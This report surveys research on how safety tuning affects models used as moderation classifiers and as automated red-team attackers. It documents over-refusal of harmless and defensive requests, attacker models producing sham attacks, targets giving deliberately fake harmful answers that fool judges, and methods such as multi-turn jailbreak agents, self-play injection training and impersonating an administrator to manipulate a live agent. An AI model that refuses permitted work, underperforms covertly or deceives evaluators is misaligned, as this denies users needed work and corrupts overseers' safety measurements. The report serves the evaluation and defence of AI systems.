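Some weaknesses had little to do with alignment. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that all of their models, including uncensored ones, had trouble with irony, performed unevenly across targeted groups and were overconfident, so an uncensored model is not neutral.

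### Whether recognising harm and refusing are separate

Comparisons between different products can't isolate the effect of safety tuning, but researchers can look inside a single model. If a model uses the same internal signal to recognise harm and to refuse requests, a model that refuses too much should also misjudge what is harmful. If the signals are separate, it might refuse a harmless request but still classify it as harmless.

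Language models represent text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can subtract the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and treat the result as a direction that represents harm. They can find a direction for refusal in the same way, using refused and accepted requests. The cosine of two directions measures their similarity, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

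Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, did this with three small chat models. Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, which makes the signals for harmfulness and refusal hard to tell apart, so the researchers focused on the exceptions. When a model refused a harmless question, its internal representation at the end of the user's instruction generally resembled those for other harmless questions. By the end of the full prompt, just before the model began its answer, the representation resembled those for refused requests.

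They summarised the earlier reading in a harm score:

*harm score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average*

The score is averaged over all of the model's layers, and a positive score means that the model internally represents a request as harmful. Llama 2 was notorious for refusing the harmless questions in XSTest, but the ones it refused had clearly negative scores, so in some sense it had classified them correctly.

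In a further experiment, which was close to a moderation task, Zhao and colleagues asked the models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. When they strengthened the harm signal on a harmless request, the answer tended to change to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". These different effects suggest that the two signals are distinct.

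Zhao and colleagues then used the harm score as a classifier, with averages taken from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table compares it with Llama Guard 3 on requests where the chat model itself had behaved wrongly. The figures are the percentage classified correctly:

| Chat model | Harmless but refused: harm score | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but accepted: harm score | Harmful but accepted: Llama Guard 3 |
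|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 100.0 | 84.4 | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 78.5 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 91.6 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 59.4 |

The harm score did well on harmless requests that the models refused, which supports the idea that false refusals often aren't errors of judgement. But for Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the harmful requests that the model accepted also looked harmless internally. The model seems to have missed the harm in those cases, and a moderator using it might miss the same material.

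When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' harm scores on such requests barely changed. This fits one explanation of Anthropic's classifier experiment, which is that the helpful-only model could still recognise harmful requests but no longer refused them. The evidence is indirect because Zhao and colleagues used different models and much less training.

*HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between the directions for harm and refusal, but only in certain layers, mostly late ones in Llama-3.1-8B. The general pattern appears in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the change that produces a refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction in every layer.

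*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. In the models where it could measure both the harm and refusal directions, they were closely aligned, with 0.76 to 0.97 of the maximum similarity its method allowed. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose their examples. If a model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and accepts nearly all the harmless ones, the two directions come from almost the same comparison and will look alike regardless of how the model represents harm and refusal. The exceptions that Zhao and colleagues studied are therefore more informative.

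### Judging harmful text without being able to write it

A model that is bad at writing harmful text may still be good at recognising it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified parameters that three chat models relied on to produce harmful answers but hardly needed for ordinary tasks. They disabled these parameters, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model. The models became far less able to give harmful answers, even under attacks that normally defeat their refusals, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

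The parameters also overlapped between types of harm. For example, disabling those identified from malware reduced the models' ability to write hate speech. So safety training aimed at one type of harm may impair a model's ability to write training data for another, while its verdicts remain usable.

The separation wasn't perfect, as the altered models became more cautious and refused more harmless questions about financial advice. Orgad and colleagues also found that chat models separated harmful writing from ordinary abilities more cleanly than their pretrained versions did. They attribute this to alignment training, though they note that its effects are hard to distinguish from those of additional training in general.

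### What happens to judgement when refusal is removed

A more direct test is to remove a model's refusals and see whether its judgement changes. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this to OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgement was almost unchanged (0.73 against 0.75).

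OLMo-3 is an easy case because it refused little to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B refused nine of ten harmful requests in a comparable test, and removing its refusals harmed its judgement much more, lowering its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.604. Random changes of matching size left accuracy at about 0.747, so the loss wasn't simply the result of altering the model. The loss also grew as the change that removed refusals was made stronger.

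Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to what each model's refusals depend on. In OLMo-3, refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement drew on much broader moral information. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped a broad set of moral directions in the model's internal state between pairs of similar requests, the swap reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. In Llama the figures were 79% and 85%, so its refusals and judgements seem to use much of the same information.

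The OLMo-3 figures come from only 42 pairs of requests, and the gap between judgement and refusal could be due to chance. But the Llama result shows that removing refusals can do harm. An uncensored version of such a model might make worse moderation decisions even though it refuses nothing. This could partly explain why the uncensored models were less accurate in Selvaganapathy and Nasim's comparison.

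Reblitz-Richardson also followed OLMo-3 through 25 stages of training. At every stage, a simple test on the model's activations could distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. The directions representing moral content had nearly settled by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them there. In this model, safety tuning appears to have adjusted an existing understanding of morality without destroying it.

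Distinguishing a moral story from a neutral one is much easier than deciding whether an insult breaks a newspaper's rules. These results therefore make it unlikely that safety tuning erases a model's general understanding of harm, but they don't rule out smaller changes in where it separates harmful from acceptable content, and that boundary matters most in moderation.

### Differences between languages

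If safety tuning affects a model unevenly across languages, an English test may not reveal the problem. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared safety-tuned models with unaligned versions of the same models, so that a model's general weakness in a language would affect both sides. They used harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, in English and five other languages. A judge model chose the more helpful of each pair of answers, and they defined the cost of safety tuning in a language as:

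*safety cost = share of comparisons in which the unaligned model's answer won*

Yoon and colleagues tested four large open models, comparing them with versions whose refusals had been removed to stand in for unaligned models. In most cases, the models lost more from safety tuning in other languages than in English, and they often gained less protection against harmful requests there too. Qwen3 was an exception and lost less outside English, which the researchers attribute to its safety training failing to take effect in those languages.

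The hardest set of questions was the only one where refusals explained most of the safety-tuned models' losses to the unaligned models. On the other two sets, the safety-tuned models refused little more often but still lost comparisons, usually because their answers were less detailed or less practical. This is more worrying for a moderator's written explanations than for its one-word verdicts, which can't become less detailed.

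Removing refusals can have side effects, as it did in Llama, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two models from the same base model, Qwen3-8B. Both received 60,000 multilingual instructions. One then received 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The model trained without the safety examples won 57.9% of the English comparisons but only 39.5% to 43.8% of those in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The English safety examples had most of their effect in English. A win rate below 50% doesn't show that the safety-tuned model was better, because the judge could also declare a tie.

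Yoon and colleagues used this design to measure helpfulness, but it is also the right one for settling whether safety tuning harms moderation. A researcher could give both models the same labelled comments and compare their recall, false-positive rates and refusals. Any consistent difference would come from the 20,000 examples that differed. This test would need modest computing by the field's standards and would be far more informative than another comparison of unrelated products.

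Some of the weakness outside English may start before safety tuning. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages were very similar (cosine about 0.90). But the signal was much stronger in English, and a simple classifier using the model's activations was about seven percentage points more accurate in English. Removing refusals from such a model would not strengthen its harm signal in Hindi.

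### Base models also refuse

Base models can also refuse harmful instructions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to a chat version of each. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless instructions.

These rates are rough, because Kissane and colleagues counted stock phrases at the start of each answer, and small changes in the prompt greatly affect how base models respond. Pythia-12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a follow-up check. When the prompt opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, often with a claim that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

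Base models may refuse harmful requests partly because recent pretraining data contains ChatGPT's refusals, copied from the web. This can't fully explain it, because LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, and almost all of its data was collected before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the moralising ones of its chat version. People also turn down harmful requests in ordinary text, so a base model continuing a conversation with an "assistant" may predict that the assistant would do the same.

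Pretraining data matters too. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's data and that Alibaba had trained Qwen2 partly on instructions and on text written by an earlier model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) went further and built safety into pretraining itself. Its base model completed unsafe prompts in 11% of attempts, compared with 44% for a standard base model.

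Chat training seems to build on these early refusals in some models and replace them in others. Kissane and colleagues found that the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 and a small Qwen model used much the same internal signal to refuse. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the base and chat signals were only weakly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.155.

A base model's refusals needn't be a problem for a developer who is fine-tuning it as a classifier, but the classifier could still inherit the idea of harm behind them. The base model may also be worse at recognising abuse if its developer removed most abusive text from the pretraining data. Developers should therefore check how a base model was pretrained before assuming that it's the neutral option.

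### Choosing a starting model

To get verdicts by prompting a model, the newspaper should start with an ordinary chat model and test it on the newspaper's own comments. If the model still refuses to label some comments after the newspaper has improved the prompt, an uncensored model is worth trying, but the newspaper should use it only if it labels those comments accurately.

A developer fine-tuning a classifier has more reason to start from a base model when the policy is narrow, particularly if it allows things that chatbots usually treat as harmful. When the policy covers the usual broad categories, a chat model should have less to unlearn because what it treats as harmful will mostly match the policy. No experiment described here tests this directly. gpt-oss-safeguard started from a chat model and performed respectably on TRACE, which shows that a chat model can work but not that it's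 the best starting point. If the developer can afford two training runs, the safest choice is to repeat Anthropic's experiment on a small scale, with the same data and settings for both starting models.

| Job | Starting model the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts from a prompt, without fine-tuning | An ordinary safety-tuned chat model | Weak to moderate: aligned models were more accurate than uncensored ones, but the models differed in other ways |
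| A fine-tuned classifier for a narrow custom policy | A base model | Moderate: a controlled experiment, but with one model and one policy |
| A fine-tuned classifier for a broad standard policy | No clear favourite; compare a base model with a chat model | Weak: chat models have produced usable guards, but without a matched comparison |

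## Choosing a model to play the attacker

A classifier has to recognise harmful text, but an attacker has to write messages that get another model to produce it. Safety tuning interferes more with writing attacks, and an attacker that refuses or writes weak attacks can make a weak target look robust.

### The attacker, the target and the judge

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues, mostly from DeepMind, used a language model to find questions that made a chatbot offensive, instead of paying people to write them. The chatbot was Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, plus a written introduction that made it converse like an assistant. Gopher also played the attacker and wrote half a million opening questions. The chatbot answered each one, and a smaller model, fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies, flagged 18,444 of the answers,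 or 3.7%.

The attacker had little reason to refuse, because it was a base model and only had to write ordinary questions. About 2.3% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human adversaries.

Later attackers hold whole conversations. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, describe a system from Meta that works like this:

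1. The tester gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the target to explain something it should refuse to explain.
2. The attacker writes private notes on how the conversation is going, followed by a message.
3. The program sends only the message to the target, which sees what it would see from an ordinary user.
4. The program shows the target's reply to the attacker, which writes another message, for up to five turns.
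5. The judge reads the goal and each reply, and decides whether the reply is unsafe.

A conversation counts as a success if it contains at least one unsafe reply, and a goal counts as a success if at least one of its *k* conversations succeeds. With ten conversations per goal, the system succeeded on 97% of 100 goals against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4-Turbo.

Repeated tries raise these figures a lot. If each conversation has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, then:

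*success rate within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If all goals were equally difficult, an attacker that succeeds in 20% of conversations would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at the same goal. Goals vary in difficulty, so the gain from repeated attempts is usually smaller.

In some systems the judge also guides the attack. The judge in *ATTCK-R* scores each reply 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation or 2 for a severe violation, and the attacker receives the score before writing its next message. Only a 2 counts as success. A mistake by this judge can therefore misdirect the attack as well as distort the final count of successes.

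### What happens when the attacker refuses

When Llama-3.3-70B played the attacker in *ATTCK-R*, it either refused openly, which halted the program, or produced sham attacks, which were correctly formatted but weren't real attempts at the goal.

The experimenters measured how often Llama-3.3-70B produced a usable attack, out of 100 goals. The table sets this beside the success rates that willing attackers from the Qwen-3 family achieved against the same targets:

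| Target | Goals with a usable attack from Llama-3.3-70B | Success rate with Qwen-3 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 65% |

An attacker model's willingness to carry out attacks mattered far more than its size. If a tester had used Llama-3.3-70B and counted every goal for which it didn't complete an attack as a failure, the success rate against Llama-3.2-1B could not have exceeded 16%, even though that target is easy to break. The actual rate would probably have been lower, because the attacks that Llama-3.3-70B did complete were typically weak. The smallest Qwen-3 attacker, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, averaged a 65% success rate across all the targets.

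Sham attacks are worse than open refusals because they are harder to notice. An open refusal causes an error that somebody will investigate, while a sham attack produces a complete conversation, with polite replies from the target and a verdict of "no violation". Forcing the attacker to use the right format removes the errors, but it may only turn open refusals into sham attacks. The experimenters reduced sham attacks by rewriting the attacker's instructions, but not by enough to make the model usable.

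### Checking that the attacker is trying

A tester can expose a sham attacker by running it against a target that should be easy to break. Suppose the shop with the secret discount code runs 50 test conversations, and the attacker gets the code in two of them. The tester then repeats the test on a copy of the chatbot that has the code but no instruction to keep it secret. An attacker that asks this copy for the code should nearly always get it. If the attacker succeeds 48 times out of 50, the low rate against the real chatbot is evidence that it resists this attacker. If the attacker succeeds only five times, it isn't asking for the code in most conversations.

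In a test of harmful requests, an uncensored model can serve as the easy target. The tester should still keep its answers contained, since the test is meant to make it produce harmful text.

A weak attempt is enough to break an easy target, so testing on one won't show whether the attacker is making a real effort. The tester therefore also needs a target of medium difficulty, such as an older model that other attackers have broken on about half of the same goals. The tester can also send each goal to the target word for word, without an attacker, to check whether using the attacker makes success less likely.

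It also helps to have a person, or another model, read a sample of the attacker's messages and mark whether each conversation really pursued its goal. The result can be split into two parts:

*attack success rate = share of goals genuinely attempted × success rate on those goals*

A 12% success rate could mean that the attacker tried every goal and succeeded on 12%, or that it tried only a fifth of them and succeeded on 60% of those. The target would be much less safe in the second case.

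### Why the attacker's ability matters

Safety-tuned models tended to refuse to play the attacker, so researchers often chose models with little safety tuning, such as Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. These models were also weak. The versions later tested as attackers scored 25% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, while Qwen-2.5-72B scored 62%.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets to measure how much the choice of attacker matters. They first trained 22 open models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't confuse the comparison. This training barely changed most exam scores but lowered some models' instruction-following scores by up to 18 percentage points. Each attacker then had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful goals, using two methods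 of attack, and a separate judge scored every reply.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Targets became harder to break as their own scores rose, and success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues therefore related success to the capability gap between the two models, which they defined using the logit, a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

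*logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))*

*gap = logit(attacker's exam score) − logit(target's exam score)*

The gap is zero when the models score the same, and positive when the attacker is more capable. For each target, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

*success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(k × gap + b))*

The slope *k* is how strongly success depends on the gap, and *b* sets how vulnerable the target is to an equally capable attacker. For Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 41% on the exam, *k* was 1.45 and *b* was −0.43. Vicuna-13B's score of 25% gives a gap of −1.10 − (−0.36), or about −0.73. The exponent's *k × gap + b* is then about −1.50, and the predicted success rate is 18%. Doing the same for two other attackers gives:

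| Attacker | Exam score | Gap | Predicted success against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 25% | −0.73 | 18% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 40% | −0.04 | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 62% | 0.85 | 69% |

The target in every row is Llama-3.1-8B. A tester who had only Vicuna-13B as an attacker might conclude that the target was fairly safe, while a tester with Qwen-2.5-72B would find that attacks on it usually succeeded.

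A developer who tests each new chatbot with the same attacker model will probably see the attacker's success rate fall. The new chatbot does resist that attacker better, but people outside the company will be using newer attackers, so the fall may overstate how much safer the chatbot has become.

An attack's success also depends on how well the target has been safety-tuned, which differed greatly among targets with similar abilities. When attacker and target are equally capable, the fitted curves predict a success rate of about 94% against Qwen-2.5-7B and under 2% against Llama-2-7B. The early Llama models were so resistant that the curve fitted them badly, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the general trend.

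The curve was also less reliable for the strongest targets. It explained 75% of the variation in success rates against Llama-3.1-8B, but only 29% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and three of OpenAI's reasoning models. All four were more capable than every attacker in the study, so there was no evidence about attackers that match them. The exam is also only an indirect measure of skill at attacking. Success tracked scores in the social sciences more closely than scores in science and mathematics, which could mean that persuasion matters, although capable models score well in nearly every subject. A model trained specifically to attack could do much better than its exam score suggests.

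### Reasoning models as attackers

Panfilov and colleagues altered their attackers to stop them refusing. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave only written instructions to four unmodified reasoning models, which work through a problem privately before they answer. Each held ten-turn conversations with nine targets about 70 harmful requests. Three judge models rated the targets' replies from 0 to 5, and only a 5, for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as success.

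| Attacker | Requests that succeeded | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | Stopped after succeeding, sometimes by refusing to go on |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | Kept asking for more detail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | Often thanked the target and stopped |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Revealed its plan, or began defending against the attack |

None of the four models is reported to have refused the task at the start. DeepSeek-R1 refused later, when it recognised that the target had produced something harmful, even though its instructions expressly told it not to refuse at that point. The attack had already succeeded by then, so these refusals had little effect on the success rate. They would matter more to a tester who wanted to know how much detail the target would eventually give.

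The percentages appear to count a request as successful if any of the nine targets gave a fully harmful answer, which is a generous measure. The study's headline figure of 97% pools all 36 combinations of attacker and target, so it mostly reflects the weakest targets. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave fully harmful answers to two of the 70 requests, compared with 63 for DeepSeek-V3.

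The attacks did make a difference, though. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the same requests directly, DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to about 4% of them, and no other target had a higher rate.

Qwen3 235B's failure is odd, because smaller models from the same family were the only ones that worked consistently in *ATTCK-R*. A difference in set-up may explain it. The *ATTCK-R* program keeps the attacker's plan in a separate field and passes on only the message, which makes it harder for the attacker to reveal the plan. Hagendorff and colleagues relied on the model itself not to reveal it. A tester therefore can't choose an attacker from a published ranking alone, and also has to test the model in the program that will run it.

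Qwen3 235B also shows that a sham attack can come from confusion rather than reluctance. A model that loses track of its role as the attacker produces the same harmless conversation as one that has learned not to attack. Testing against the easy target reveals both failures, but clearer instructions or a better program might help a confused model, whereas a reluctant one may need replacing.

### Whether refusal still limits attackers in 2026

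Refusals still hinder testers who rely on ordinary safety-tuned models. Most of the instruction-tuned models that *ATTCK-R* (2026) tried as attackers refused to write attacks, even when told that the task was red-teaming. The paper calls this the most significant limit on how far its results generalise.

*ATTCK-R* is weaker evidence about the newest models than its date suggests, because the only refusing attacker for which it gives figures is Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024. The cyber-defence study by Campbell and colleagues also used older models, but it suggests why models playing the attacker might be especially prone to refusal. The models it tested refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" at 2.72 times the rate of neutral ones. They also refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, which is defensive work. A request to write an attack contains the same vocabulary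 and has a more alarming purpose.

Refusal is less of an obstacle for anyone who can switch models. The reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested were widely available and mostly complied when asked to play the attacker, and open models with their refusals removed are another option. A large developer can use a helpful-only model, as Meta did, or train its own attacker, as OpenAI did for *GPT-Red*. Refusal is therefore mainly a problem for outside researchers and small companies, who may have to use whichever capable model complies.

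Such a tester should start with the most capable models available and drop any that fail against the easy target. A second attacker from a different family is worth keeping if the budget allows, because one attacker's failure is little evidence that a target is safe, even though one attacker's success is enough to show that it's vulnerable.

### Mistakes by the judge

A good attacker is useful only if the judge counts its successes correctly. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examined how 76 red-teaming studies defined harmfulness. The most common approach, used in 23 studies, was to borrow an earlier study's definition, and only three studies used human annotators. One older method counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, so a harmless change of subject would count as a success.

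Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results. The experimenters behind *ATTCK-R* compared their judge, gpt-oss-20b, with human labels on 279 conversations. It wrongly reported a violation in 15 of 157 harmless conversations (9.6%) and missed 18 of 122 real violations (14.8%). If *F* is the false-positive rate and *M* is the share of real successes missed, then:

*observed success rate = (1 − M) × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)*

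This judge makes a low attack success rate look higher than it is and a high one look lower. Of 1,040 attack results that people labelled for *What Counts as Attack Success?*, only 48 (4.6%) were real successes. A judge with the error rates above would find about 41 of them but also count about 95 failed attacks as successes. The observed success rate would be 13%, and most of the reported successes would be false.

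At the other end of the scale, *ATTCK-R* reports an average success rate of 70.6% and uses the formula to estimate a true rate of about 70%. Its own figures actually give about 80%, so the estimate contains an arithmetic error. The corrected number isn't reliable either, because the judge's error rates are for violations of any kind, while the success rate counts only severe ones. But the judging error could clearly be larger than the 2.5 percentage points *ATTCK-R* allows for. Its comparison between attack methods is more reliable, because the same judge scored them all.

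Most of the money is best spent on the judge that does the final count of successful attacks. Panfilov and colleagues swapped the judge inside the attack loop while keeping the attacker fixed, and found that the success rate within 25 tries hardly changed. A better judge helped only when the tester had to pick one attempt in advance, because it was better at choosing the most promising one.

### Answers that only look harmful

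Some targets answer harmful requests with deliberately wrong information. In an example from *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B described how to make two dangerous chemicals that don't exist. The answer would be useless to a criminal, but a judge that can't check the chemistry would record a successful attack.

The experimenters tested more than 80 models by giving them harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking an answer. Many tended to fake, but GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. Faking followed no clear pattern even within model families; for example, Grok 3 Mini faked more than Grok 3. These results don't show how often models fake answers in ordinary use, because the instructions suggested faking and gave examples.

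In a separate test, the experimenters told models to write convincing fakes and passed them to eight commonly used judges. The fakes fooled all of them, including two designed to separate willingness to answer from the quality of the answer. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard did best, but probably only because it misses so much harmful text in general.

Fake answers raise the measured success rate and sham attacks lower it, so the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a judge reports 20 successes on 50 goals, or 40%. If eight of the answers are fakes, the attacker succeeded on only 12 goals. If it also made no real attempt at 20 of the goals, those 12 successes came from 30 genuine attempts, and the rate is again 40%. The reported rate would be right by luck, and correcting only one of the errors would make it wrong.

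Fake answers can also end an attack too early. An attacker that stops after apparent success, as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to, would probably stop at a convincing fake even if further attempts could have drawn a real answer from the target.

A tester with access to the target's internal activations can often detect fakes. The experimenters trained a simple classifier on activations from honest and dishonest statements of fact, then checked it on mathematics problems rewritten to involve harmful subjects. These problems have known answers, so a wrong answer from a model that could solve the harmless version was a verifiable fake. The table shows how well the classifier separated fakes from correct answers, compared with GPT-5 reading the target's written reasoning and answer (F1 scores, in percent):

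| Target | Classifier on activations | GPT-5 reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3 | 0.0 |

Both methods worked on the larger models but failed on the small one. The classifier flagged more than 99% of the three larger models' fake answers to actual harmful requests and fewer than 5% of their answers to ordinary requests. But it stopped working on models whose written reasoning didn't reflect what they were doing, and outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's activations.

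Testers can avoid much of the problem by choosing goals whose success a program can check. The shop's tester doesn't need a judge model to decide whether an attack worked, because a program can compare any code the chatbot gives out with the real one. If the chatbot makes up a code after repeated requests, it won't match and the attack doesn't count. For other goals, someone who knows the subject should check a sample of the reported successes.

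## Training a dedicated attacker

A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a dedicated attacker, rewarding the model whenever an attack works, instead of instructing an existing model to attack. This should produce a stronger attacker, and it gives the developer a steady supply of new attacks for training other models to resist.

### Why prompting may not be enough

Training a model to resist attacks takes many examples. OpenAI's post on *GPT-Red* explains that human red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, and can't supply enough varied attacks for training. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can also learn the particular patterns in that set and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

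A prompted attacker can write any number of attacks, but they may be repetitive or weak. OpenAI found that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. It addressed this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covered both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in material such as emails or web pages. Indirect injections had been hard to automate because attackers' goals vary so much. One attack might try to steal a file and another might only try to make the model reply in a different language, and no single judge could score both.

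OpenAI later trained an attacker to test its Atlas browser. The company argued that reinforcement learning resembles how human attackers work, since they also try strategies and repeat the ones that succeed.

In an early experiment in *GPT-Red*, a helpful-only model with no special training tried to make a target break its standing instructions. It succeeded more often when it could see the result of each attempt before making the next than when it made the same number of separate attempts.

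In the other, OpenAI trained a small GPT-5-series defender against each of three attackers. One had only instructions, another could also test its attacks on the defender, and the third started as a helpful-only model and kept training alongside the defender. The defender that faced the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI started the full version of GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. It then used self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train together. Suppose a defender's task is to summarise a market report. A round of training works like this:

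1. The program picks the task, one defender from a varied group, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside address.
2. The attacker writes an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
3. The program checks that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns zero reward.
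4. The program inserts a valid attack into the report, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the defender sends the password. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the summary.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The exact rewards depend on the task, but a simplified version, in which each term is 0 or 1, would be:

*attacker's reward = attack is valid × goal achieved*

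*defender's reward = goal not achieved × original task completed*

The defender earns its reward only if it both resists the attack and finishes the summary. If resisting were enough, it might learn to ignore every document it opened. Neither side earns a reward when an attack only confuses the defender, so that it doesn't send the password or finish the summary.

The attacker can change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it can query the defender only a limited number of times. It is usually given just the user's latest message and the text it may alter. Sometimes it is also given information that most outsiders would not have, namely a full record of what the defender did after an attack and the probabilities of the words in the defender's output.

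The validity check stops the attacker from earning rewards by cheating. A real attacker might control part of a web page but not the search tool that fetched it, so we would learn nothing useful from an attack that altered the tool. OpenAI used ordinary programs and language models to reject such attacks.

Using several defenders keeps the attacks varied. When OpenAI trained an attacker against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

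GPT-Red's attacks became more sophisticated during training. At first it wrote blunt commands to ignore previous instructions, and later it discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the target's private reasoning. The whole training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

### What the headline results measure

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a replica of a public competition in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training, so it wasn't just repeating attacks it had learned there.

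But GPT-5.1 was an old target by then and had never trained on attacks of this kind. OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several of GPT-5.1's successors.

Part of GPT-Red's lead also came from being able to test its attacks. A prompted GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it couldn't test its attacks, and considerably better when it could. The benefit of training is therefore the gap between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 when both can test their attacks. OpenAI compared the two again on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. The two models made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress.

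The test also did not measure people's ability to think of new scenarios, because OpenAI fixed the scenarios in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

Another test used a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation. It then pretended to be a trusted administrator and got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

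This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system. It is little evidence of how often GPT-Red would succeed elsewhere, because the test covered only one machine and three goals, and few attackers would have such a good simulation to practise on. Impersonating an administrator is also a fairly obvious idea, and OpenAI reports no comparison with people attacking the same machine.

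The third figure measures a model's defence against attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, the attack is in the user's own message, as when a customer tries to talk a shop's chatbot into revealing its discount code.

The 84% and 0.05% figures measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-Red's success rate fell from one to the other. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful indirect injection, while the 0.05% is the average success rate of individual direct injection attempts. In a test modelled on the competition, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was somewhat below 4%. If it were exactly 4% and every attempt were independent, 20 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.05%, the chance would be 1%.

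Some attacks that count as successes exploit loopholes in the test more than weaknesses in the target. In one example, the target's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly used ambiguities like this.

### Robustness to a new attacker

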